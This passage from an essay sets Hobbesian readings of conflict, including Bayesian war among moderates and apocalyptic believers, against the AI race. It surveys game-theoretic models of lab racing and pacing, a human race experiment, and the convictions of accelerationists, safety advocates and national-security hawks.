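The dominator does better by attacking, whatever the moderate does. The moderate would prefer peace but can see that the dominator will attack, so it attacks too, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Both would have been better off if neither had attacked.

Two moderates like mutual peace best, which puts them in an assurance game. Eggers thinks they will usually attack anyway, because a wrong guess could kill them and so they choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Schaefer and Sohn object that mutual peace is an equilibrium of the assurance game, so the game alone is no reason to expect war. Real people can also talk, signal their intentions or wait to see what the other does. Eggers can answer that moderates have good grounds for fear, because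 dominators exist and because even moderates will fight over food that only one of them can have.

### War among people who want peace

Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, argues that Hobbes considered uncertainty, rather than selfishness, the main cause of conflict, and that any model without uncertainty is therefore wrong. Chung uses a Bayesian game, in which players do not know what kind of person they face and must act on probabilities. In this game, war can break out even when most people would strictly prefer to cooperate.

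Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a moderate gets 10 from living in peace with a stranger, 5 from attacking a stranger who meant no harm, −50 if both attack, and −100 if only the stranger attacks. When the moderate puts the chance that the stranger will attack at 5 percent, holding back is worth 4.5 on average and attacking 2.25, so the moderate holds back. At 10 percent, holding back is worth −1 and attacking −0.5, so the moderate attacks.

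If one stranger in ten is a dominator and the other nine are moderates who want peace, every moderate who reasons like this will still attack. The chance of meeting an attacker then rises from 10 percent to 100 percent.

Chung also finds that the value people place on their own lives is central to Hobbes's pessimistic conclusion. In the example, a moderate attacks when the chance of being attacked is above about 9 percent. If the two violent outcomes were ten times worse, at −500 and −1,000, the moderate would attack when the chance was above about 1 percent. So people who fear death are usually safest obeying a government that protects them, but without one they may be safest striking first.

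People with a transcendent interest can make the same calculation about something other than their lives. If the −1,000 stands for the destruction of the weaver's church, he will be just as quick to attack, and the risk of dying in the attempt may not deter him. But a believer who thinks killing is always a sin would hold back even if he were certain of being attacked. So people's beliefs still affect whether they attack, however uncertain they are about each other.

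Schaefer and Sohn build a model in which people care how much they have compared with others, and nobody knows how much this matters to anybody else. Trust breaks down until everyone attacks, even if there are no dominators. Including these comparisons brings the game theorists closer to Abizadeh, though wanting to have more than a neighbour is different from being angry at an insult.

Kavka used a prisoner's dilemma that the same players face repeatedly, so they have reputations to protect. Schaefer and Sohn doubt that this model gives Hobbes the result he wanted. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. If there is no known last round, rational players may cooperate indefinitely without needing a sovereign.

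A repeated game suits nuclear deterrence, where a few governments deal with each other for decades and all want to survive. That helps explain Kavka's view that Lloyd's Hobbes was probably truer to history and his own more useful. Only Lloyd reports this view, and the first half of it supports Lloyd's own reading. But Eggers similarly concedes that Hobbes says too little about the possible actions, outcomes and probabilities to support a detailed model, so anyone who fills in the gaps is building a new Hobbesian theory.

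Which reading of Hobbes is more useful depends on the conflict. Lloyd was thinking of suicide attackers, whom the columnist Thomas Friedman called "undeterrables", when she defended the relevance of her own reading to Marshall.

### Believers who welcomed the upheaval

In a letter of 1662, quoted in *Tempering Apocalyptic Ideals* (Jones 2022), Hobbes told Charles II that he had written *Leviathan* because ministers had used the doctrine of Christ's kingdom as a pretext for rebellion, and he had wanted "to see the bottom of that doctrine". This is strong evidence for Lloyd's reading, though not quite as strong as it looks, because the book's theology had caused a scandal and Hobbes had good reason to offer the restored king a loyal motive. But he had already written in *Leviathan* that misreading the kingdom of God was "the greatest, and main abuse of Scripture".

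Many people in England believed that the world was in its last days, and Jones shows that they included some of the most powerful. Joseph Mede, a Cambridge theologian, published an influential study of the Book of Revelation in 1627, and a member of Parliament translated it in 1643 with official approval. Ministers told Parliament in sermons that it was fighting the beast of the Apocalypse. The Fifth Monarchy Men, a sect that arose in the late 1640s, wanted "King Jesus" as the only sovereign and his saints as the only government. Under Major-General Thomas Harrison, they pressed Cromwell to dissolve one parliament and set up another.

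The Fifth Monarchy Men took the chaos around the fall of Charles I as a sign that Christ's kingdom was near, so it did not frighten them. William Aspinwall, one of their writers, celebrated the king's execution as the fulfilment of a prophecy. This is a serious problem for chapter 13, where Hobbes expects people to want a government once they see how terrible life is without one. It is also a problem for the games above, in which everyone prefers mutual peace to mutual attack. Someone who thinks the collapse of earthly governments will bring Christ's rule may prefer mutual attack, and assuring them that the other side will hold back would not help.

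Apocalyptic hopes are also harder to satisfy than the weaver's scruples. The weaver objects to one command, and the king could make peace with him by withdrawing it. Jones argues that apocalyptic movements troubled Hobbes because they expect perfection, so any new ruler will disappoint them as the last one did. Many Puritans had hoped that James I would destroy the papacy, which they considered the Antichrist. Under his son Charles, a growing number feared that the Church of England was itself the Antichrist.

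Hobbes's response resembles what Lloyd calls redescription. He let believers keep their hope for the kingdom of God, but argued that for now it can exist only as a "natural" kingdom, in which God rules through reason, and that their own state was already part of it. He admitted that states sometimes command idolatry and kill innocent people. As Jones notes, some find this view deeply unsatisfying or even blasphemous. Hobbes lets the weaver keep his goal and shows him another way to reach it, but he asks people who are waiting for a perfect kingdom to accept an imperfect one, at least for the present.

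Game theorists could still point out that the religious rebels in a passage of *Leviathan* that Jones quotes are weighing one harm against another.

### Different conflicts, or different stages of one

Each reading may be right about a different kind of conflict. Hobbes's kings, with their forts and spies, can threaten one another out of distrust alone. Lloyd's account makes religious rebels easier to understand, and Abizadeh's does the same for rivals for status. Abizadeh also applies his account to states, and says that keeping the peace between them takes both coercion and the "soft power" to shape characters and defuse status competition. This raises the question, discussed in *Are Hobbesian States as Passionate as Hobbesian Individuals?* (2023), of whether states themselves, and not just their rulers, can have passions.

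A conflict may also change character as it goes on. In the English Civil War, the religious convictions of Presbyterian ministers helped to start the rebellion, and the war then gave rise to new convictions. The Fifth Monarchy Men appeared only after years of fighting, which they took as evidence for their beliefs.

The same could happen in the weaver's town. A preacher convinces the weaver that the service is idolatrous, the weaver insults the baker, and the fighting that follows drives out the king's officers. A miller, who has no opinion about the service and no quarrel with anyone, then buys a musket because his neighbours have bought theirs. By then, persuading the weaver that he may attend the service would not disarm the miller. If the officers came back in force, the miller could put his musket away the same day, but the weaver would still think that attending the service would damn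 him, and the baker would still remember the insult.

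## The view that incentives are enough to explain the AI race

People who think incentives are enough to explain the AI race expect developers with very different beliefs to act alike. One developer may believe that AI will cure every disease and another that it could kill everyone. On this view, both speed up because they have fast-moving rivals and could gain a fortune by staying ahead of them. If that is right, we can predict what developers will do without knowing what they believe.

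### Why beliefs might make no difference

If a developer thinks a catastrophe is equally likely whichever company wins, holding back would not make the developer any safer, so fear of the catastrophe gives it no reason to slow down. Its choice depends only on the difference between winning and losing, and a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent makes the same choice as one who puts it at 2 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to AGI as a winner-take-all contest, describes the danger as "a shared catastrophic externality that cancels out".

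The risk cancels out only if it is the same whoever wins and however fast they go. Developers who consider themselves more careful than their rivals have an extra reason to race, because they think their victory would be safer. Developers who think that speed causes the danger have a reason to slow down, but they alone would bear the disadvantages of slowing down, while everyone would share the benefit.

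Competition may also filter out people whose beliefs would make them slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those "prepared to throw safety out the window" may be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Only fast developers would then remain in the lead, even if many had started out with scruples. But this filter selects for speed whatever the motive, so an accelerationist willing to lose money to go faster would also get through.

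Some of the people leading the AI race say they would rather not be racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Someone in Hobbes's state of nature might say roughly the same about giving up the right to everything.

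### What a commercial prize can explain

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to work out how much of the race a commercial prize could explain. In the model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize of commercial leadership but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

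Racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a common rule held all three labs to the most profitable pace, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. This result doesn't require anyone in the model to care about humanity, because the rule maximizes only the labs' own expected gains.

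To see why the labs race anyway, consider what one more month of delay is worth to them. Gan measures its benefit by how much it lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Labs under a common rule accept the extra month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, the cost of waiting a month longer for their money. A lab deciding alone accepts it only if it lowers the hazard by at least

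Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825,

or 33 times as much. N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is three times the cost of waiting, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second and much larger term is the lab's fear of losing the prize.

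If a lottery awarded the prize instead, so that speed could not win it, the labs would still decide separately but would take 55 months, with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, so that none could get ahead, they would slow down even further, to the pace of the common rule. Both changes affect the labs' situation but not their beliefs.

The share of the danger that comes from the prize depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing the prize first closes about 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to take into account all of the hazard it causes, removing the prize then closes only about 39 percent of the gap.

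A more serious problem is that Gan did not measure how much labs care about the prize. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the value of κ that makes this an equilibrium. Impatience and the shared hazard account for 0.0075 of the 0.0825, and Gan attributes the rest to the prize. But labs with no prize to win would race just as fast if they valued arriving a month earlier at 2.75 percent of everything at stake, as an accelerationist who regards delay as a moral loss might. The model therefore shows that a large enough prize would cause the race, but not whether the prize is what actually motivates the labs.

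The view that incentives are enough to explain the race makes a testable prediction. In September 2026, five leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the chipmaker Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. If the companies slowed down despite that incentive, profit would seem a poor explanation of their behavior.

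### When pacing pays

Profit can also motivate restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing flat out) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capabilities pass the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Pacing means staying exactly level with the threshold.

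The model needs five quantities:

- g is the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of the firms' top speed.
- α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit.
- β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers its profit. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow at the rate α − β when they race side by side.
- r is the discount rate, or how quickly profits lose value to the firm the further off they are.
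- λ is the hazard, or the yearly risk of disaster once capabilities are past the threshold.

In the simplest case, the hazard is the same however far past the threshold the firms have gone. A profit stream that starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate is then worth 1 divided by (the discount rate plus the hazard minus the growth rate). If both firms race forever from the threshold, each firm's future is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times its current yearly profit. If both pace, profits grow more slowly but neither firm runs any risk, and each firm's future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times that profit. Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is the growth rate the firms give up by pacing.

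With g = 0.5, α − β = 0.04 and r = 0.05, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, profits grow by 4 percent a year in a race and by 2 percent under pacing, and the threshold for λ is 2 percent a year. The last column of the table also depends on α itself, which I set at 0.07, so β is 0.03.

| Yearly hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
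| 1% | 50 | 33.3 | Racing only |
| 2% | 33.3 | 33.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 3% | 25 | 33.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 4% | 20 | 33.3 | Pacing only |

At 1 percent, permanent pacing can't be sustained, because either firm can race and guarantee itself at least 50 whatever its rival does. (Fudenberg and Koh prove that low risk rules out every other arrangement too, but only for firms that discount the future more steeply than these do.) At 4 percent, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that was slightly ahead would do better to slow down for a while and gain a period of safety, even if it knew that its rival would never slow down. Constant racing stops being an equilibrium at a hazard of (1 − g)α, which is 3.5 percent here.

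When the risk is between 2 and 3.5 percent, the firms could end up either pacing or racing. At 3 percent, pacing is worth 33.3 to each firm and racing only 25. If each would respond to any breach by racing forever, a firm that broke away would get 25 instead of 33.3, so neither does. But if both are already racing, neither gains by slowing down alone. The other firm's capabilities would still be past the threshold, so the slower firm would lose profit without reducing the risk. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do, so at this level of risk incentives alone no longer predict a race.

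Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can develop a model in private for some time before its rival finds out, it can build a lead that it keeps even after the rival retaliates. How much this matters depends on the hazard. With the numbers above, at a hazard of 2.05 percent, the firms would go on pacing only if secret development were discovered within about 13 months. At 3 percent, they would go on pacing even if it went undiscovered for 30 years.

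Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm in their model cares about a disaster only because it would end the firm's profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to other people, but they don't investigate whether real developers do.

### Rivals who might never stop

In their earlier *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine firms that doubt each other's motives. In their model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and the danger comes only from pushing the technology further. Each firm would like to stop if the other did, but thinks its rival may be what game theorists call a "crazy" type, one that will never stop.

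If a firm stops and its rival turns out to be crazy, the firm loses its place in the market and the danger continues. When trust is too low, both firms therefore race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational. With more trust, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria. As trust rises further, two rational firms become less and less likely to race forever.

Very little trust can be enough for firms to stop racing. In one of their numerical examples, racing to ruin is the only equilibrium if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent, and it stops being an equilibrium above about 17 percent. But a firm risks little by stopping first in this example, because disaster comes very quickly. If racing were less dangerous, the firms would need more trust to stop.

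Openness does not always help firms stop racing. If firms can see quickly that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes less risky, but so does waiting for the rival to stop first. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can therefore make firms less willing to stop together.

Chung's moderates attacked strangers because one stranger in ten might be a dominator. An AI company may likewise race because it suspects that a competitor believes progress must never pause, and a government may do so because it thinks its rival would accept any risk to win. These suspicions can have this effect even if they are false. This supports the incentive view, since it explains how a race could look like a clash of fanatics even if no racer is a fanatic. But it also means that predicting the race requires knowing what the racers believe about each other's convictions.

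### Stopping out of self-interest

*Racing to Ruin* is about firms, but states have more to lose than profits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) argues that two states concerned only with their own survival, prosperity and position might both choose a moratorium on superintelligence. Most critics of a moratorium argue instead that each state would have too much to gain by breaking it.

In the model, each state either races or pauses. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If there is a loss of control, both states lose C. The chance of this is 15 percent if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner paused.

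Suppose the two states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing, so W is 1. With the model's setting for well-informed rivals, a state that races against a pausing one raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. Its best choice then depends on C:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust.
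- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

When the states are less sure how much capability it would take to win, speed gives less of an advantage, and the two cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. In an unequal race, the state that is ahead can also pause while the one behind races to catch up.

A C of 8.9 means that losing control is about nine times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Many people would put human extinction much further below defeat, so the model might seem to predict that states would already have stopped racing. The paper argues that states act on the danger they perceive, and that their perception is catching up with the actual danger. It cites polls, warnings from leading researchers, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. These are signs of growing worry, but a state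 gives up very little by signing a declaration compared with abandoning a technology it expects to make it powerful.

This argument still assumes that states are self-interested, but it lets their beliefs matter, because its conclusion depends on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be. The incentive view can accommodate this, since even the most selfish person acts on beliefs about danger. It requires only that racers pursue nothing beyond their own safety and advantage.

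Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race to AGI would bring a decisive advantage. They add that the fear of a rival gaining such an advantage is also a reason for an agreement that prevents either side from gaining one.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is more pessimistic about officials, who might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The moratorium model largely excludes such officials because it sets the payoff of a state that loses safely at 0 or above, so defeat is never as bad as a catastrophe. Someone with a civilizational conviction would reject that assumption about what states want.

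### Strangers in a race

Models can only predict what actors with given payoffs would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do when given the payoffs of a race. They paired strangers online and had each play a company.

In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in each round, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds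 in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, reaching a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent if every round was unsafe. Players who tied split the prize and faced the same kind of risk.

Two players who always chose safe development would each earn 59 units over the expected nine rounds. A player who chose unsafe development just once against an always-safe opponent would win outright and earn about 99 units on average, even with the maximum risk at 90 percent. Players therefore have a strong reason to be slightly less safe than their opponent.

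Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to be related to how often they made unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 people in the main regression, unsafe choices averaged 55.8 percent at the 60 percent maximum and 56.4 percent at the 90 percent maximum. They averaged 64.0 percent at the 10 percent maximum, a condition the researchers added after seeing how people played.

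The more interesting results are exploratory, meaning that nobody predicted them, so they need confirming in a new experiment. The odds that a player would go unsafe roughly doubled after the rival had done so. If both had just played safe, a player who was further ahead also seemed less likely to go unsafe. But this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and the estimate was in the opposite direction for players who had just gone unsafe themselves. The evidence that players respond to the rival's last move is much stronger than the evidence for the "falling behind" in the paper's title.

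We would expect players to match a rival's unsafe move if they were trying to protect their chance of the prize. But they might also have matched it because they were annoyed and wanted to retaliate, which would fit Abizadeh's reading of Hobbes better than it would fit a profit-seeker. We cannot tell from the recorded choices which motive they had.

The data don't fit a purely payoff-based account especially well either. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which strategies spread through a population according to how much they earn. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed it and report that, when earnings strongly influence which strategies spread, it predicts unsafe play 99.2 percent of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 98.0 percent at the middle one and 1.9 percent at the highest. Real people hardly changed their behaviour between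 the middle and highest levels. Fernández Domingos and Han got the model to resemble real behaviour only by making differences in earnings matter very little and adding more randomness.

Pham and colleagues also gave the game to seven AI language models. Over the first five rounds, the models' unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. The human average was 56 percent. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven patterns and found all eleven among the humans, while most of the models used only a few.

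Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most daring type raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The payoffs stayed the same, so in this game at least, they did not determine on their own how a player would behave. But following an instruction is not the same as having a conviction, and the models may not have understood the game. In a separate check, another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7 percent of the time.

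The human players passed a test of whether they understood the rules. But they were strangers from a recruitment website playing for a bonus of at most £5, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Nobody had a reason to think that a rival's victory would be a disaster for civilization or that going slowly would betray future generations, and any player who had a cause they would die for could not serve it in the game.

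## The view that convictions drive the AI race

Unlike the strangers in that experiment, many people who fund, build or oppose advanced AI say they have a cause. Some believe that people will die if AI is delayed, some that people will die if it is rushed, and some that the wrong country must not get there first. If they are sincere, a model of profit-seeking companies and security-seeking states leaves out some of their motives. But Lloyd counts an interest as transcendent only if people are willing to die for it, so proclaiming a cause is not enough.

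### Delay as a form of murder

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm a16z invests in technology companies, wrote the best-known statement of accelerationist conviction, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). In it, he says that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He seems to stand by the essay, since his firm re-released its podcast about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), on 1 January 2026.

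He starts from the premise that growth is the source of everything good. Because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited, he argues that only technology can keep growth going. He considers AI the nearest thing to a universal problem solver and believes that anyone who delays it withholds cures from the sick.

The argument depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Suppose that having advanced AI a year sooner would prevent a million deaths. If rushing also added a 1 in 8,000 chance of human extinction, it would cause a million deaths on average, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. Someone who shares Andreessen's concern for the sick but puts the added risk at 1 in 100 should therefore want to slow down.

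Andreessen doesn't say what he would give up for the cause, because he thinks it requires almost no sacrifice. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep about 2 percent of its value and society gets the rest, so an investor who grows rich this way is also a benefactor. An investor who believes this rarely has to choose between the cause and the returns. The essay may be sincere, but it is poor evidence that he would stick to the cause if it lost him money.

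Andreessen thinks that self-interest protects us from conviction. He writes that the ultimate moral defence of markets is that they give peaceful work to people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions". Hobbes similarly lists the hope of earning a comfortable life among the passions that incline people to peace. But in the same manifesto, Andreessen names enemies and "patron saints", and describes concern about "existential risk" and "trust and safety" as part of a six-decade campaign against technology and life.

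Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement for rapid, unregulated AI development, goes further. It set out to counter, and even mock, the caution of *effective altruists*, who use reason and evidence to work out how to do the most good. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (May 2026) quotes an early e/acc website: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Andreessen, by contrast, says the combination of technology and markets may be "the most pro-human thing there is". Accelerationists therefore disagree about whether the future they want has to include humans.

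### Welcoming a successor

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward), argues that AI, or people augmented by AI, will succeed humanity as it is now. His argument has four steps: no government or organization speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

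The first step in Sutton's argument, that governments could not agree to stop building AI, is close to Hobbes's state of nature. Hobbes would have taken it as a reason to set up an authority, but Sutton takes it as a reason to expect AIs to succeed humanity. He also suggests that people could choose to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. On this view, people who build AI are not sacrificing humanity's position, because humanity will lose it anyway. The argument is much weaker if governments could agree to stop.

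Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written in a similar spirit that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". In an essay (Brown, 2026, reposts a critique of it), he predicts conflict between any two species that both want to be dominant, much as Hobbes predicted enmity between two people who want the same thing. Altman's solution is for humans to merge with AI, which he calls "probably our best-case scenario". He writes that merging could mean putting electrodes in the brain or just becoming very close friends with a chatbot.

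### Survival as the cause

People who want to stop AI think everyone's life depends on stopping it. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), compared Andreessen's manifesto with a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. They find that safety and survival are MIRI's ultimate goals, and that any better future has to wait until humanity has secured them. MIRI warns that a superintelligence "will be able to destroy us" and wants states to jointly halt or strictly regulate its development.

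Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer in the same circles, says Yudkowsky supports a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing AI, even if they had nuclear weapons and the strikes risked nuclear war. Brennan defends this as the kind of trade-off governments have made since 1945. Yudkowsky would evidently risk his country's security, and many lives, to prevent extinction.

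An indefinite halt might also take away Yudkowsky's own chance to live much longer, which he badly wants. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, quotes his hopes for perfect health and immortality, which Yudkowsky thinks AI could provide if people got it right. Accepting that loss would be closer to Lloyd's standard than anything in Andreessen's manifesto, though someone who expects AI to kill him soon loses little by postponing it.

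In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old suspect with attempted murder. In a manifesto described as the suspect's, the writer says that anyone who advocates killing "must lead by example", according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. The suspect had said he feared human extinction, but his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. We can infer little from one troubled person about how many others would risk prison or death.

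Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" for their followers' violence, much as Hobbes blamed the preachers who raised rebels against Charles I. But those preachers encouraged people to defy the law, whereas Yudkowsky responded to the attack by insisting that "only law can prevent extinction".

### Building it first to keep it safe

Other people with convictions about AI safety build the technology they fear. According to Farrell, OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit because they thought commercial interests could not be trusted with AI. Some of its researchers later decided that OpenAI was not careful enough and left to found Anthropic. Brennan told Religion News Service about friends at Anthropic "who care deeply about the world going well" and parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

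These builders have another argument for staying at the frontier. OpenAI says in *Built for broad benefit* that it will need AI systems to work alongside its researchers to make enough progress on *alignment*, which means getting AI to act as its designers intend. If alignment can only be solved with the help of advanced AI, a lab that stops developing such systems can no longer help much.

An invented example shows how such people could end up racing. Suppose two labs care only about preventing a catastrophe. Each believes the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if it builds AGI first at a careful pace, and 30 percent if its rival does. If a lab races and wins, the risk rises by 5 percentage points. Labs going at the same pace are equally likely to win, and a lab that races alone wins 80 percent of the time. The table shows each lab's estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe.

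| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 20% | 30% |
| **Lab races** | 18% | 25% |

Each lab believes that racing lowers the risk, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, and each then estimates the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent instead of 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two saints, even though no one involved wants money or power. At least one lab must also be wrong to think it is the safer of the two. If they are in fact equally safe, each with a 20 percent risk at a careful pace, racing raises the true risk to 25 percent with no benefit.

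A lab's choice depends heavily on these numbers. If racing added 10 points instead of 5, a lab with a careful rival would face a 22 percent risk if it raced and 20 percent if it held back. It would then stay careful as long as it trusted its rival to do the same.

Altman, himself a participant in the race, has described something like this. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that he responded to the attack with a blog post admitting past mistakes. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as saying that the "totalizing philosophy" of being the one to control AGI "makes people do crazy things". He proposes sharing the technology widely, which would remove the prize of sole control but would not reassure anyone who thinks the technology is deadly no matter who controls it.

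### The rival who must not win

Civilizational conviction has the most support among governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Andreessen's claim that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not. They report that Altman and Amodei have said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win the race.

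Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the name *AGI Racing* to the view that a major power, usually the United States, should try to build AGI before anyone else. They find four assumptions behind it:

- It is technically feasible to build AGI, or something about as powerful, soon.
- Anyone who controls AGI while competitors do not will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough superiority to dominate the world.
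- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
- Some other actor is already racing or is likely to.

None of these assumptions requires a transcendent interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI Racing as a claim about national self-interest and distinguish it from the moral view that one side's victory would be much better for the world. The third assumption applies equally to China, since a Chinese official who expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage would have the same reason for alarm. Both countries could therefore race on these assumptions without believing they were superior.

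One way to tell self-interest from conviction would be to ask who would still want to race if the second assumption were false and AGI brought no decisive advantage. The losers could then catch up, so a state concerned only with its security could tolerate coming second. A person who finds it intolerable for a rival civilization to lead in AI would still want to race. Speakers rarely distinguish these positions in public, because they usually accept all four assumptions and never have to say what they would do without them.

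People who hold this view are willing to sacrifice money and some safety. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Under AGI Racing, a state should also avoid rules that could slow its own developers. Supporters do not usually say they would sacrifice their country's security, because they want to protect it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country which expects its enemy to gain total dominance has a reason to attack first, so racing for security could cause a war.

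Farrell traces how these ideas reached Washington. Shortly before leaving office, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, warned that it would be catastrophic if China rather than America controlled the "potentially god-like powers" of AI. Farrell concludes from off-the-record conversations that prominent officials expected AI to start improving itself soon, and that this was the main reason for denying China the best chips. If he is right, a belief from a small community of technologists changed American policy. Even so, the officials may have been acting on ordinary distrust of China.

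### Whose lives are at risk

Willingness to endanger humanity is not evidence of a transcendent interest, because a selfish gambler could make the same choice. A developer who accepts a 10 percent risk of extinction runs the same risk as everyone else and may become rich, famous or very long-lived if things go well. The weaver who defies his king, by contrast, shows that he values something above his life, because he will certainly lose it. The developer also puts other people's lives at risk, but Hobbes's rebels got their neighbours killed too, so he differs from them in this respect only in scale.

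People with safety-driven convictions hold human survival as their ideal, like the parents in Lloyd's examples who would die to protect their children. Hobbes would not have to persuade them to care about staying alive, and many of them already want what he recommends, a common authority that can make everyone stop developing AI. But if no authority will do this, threats may fail to deter them, even if they value nothing above survival, because someone who believes that everybody will die unless AI development ends has less to fear from punishment.

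The comparison with religious martyrs also fails for those who hope that AI will let them live forever. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who gave up evangelical Christianity and later shared these hopes, described them to Religion News Service as a promise of immortality and a paradise without suffering. But a Christian martyr reaches heaven by dying, while a person who expects technology to abolish death has to stay alive until it does. This makes death more frightening and delay more harmful to that person. A wish to live forever is closer to what Lloyd calls a "special prudential" interest in salvation than to selfless devotion, and it gives people a selfish reason to hurry.

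### Beliefs that created competitors

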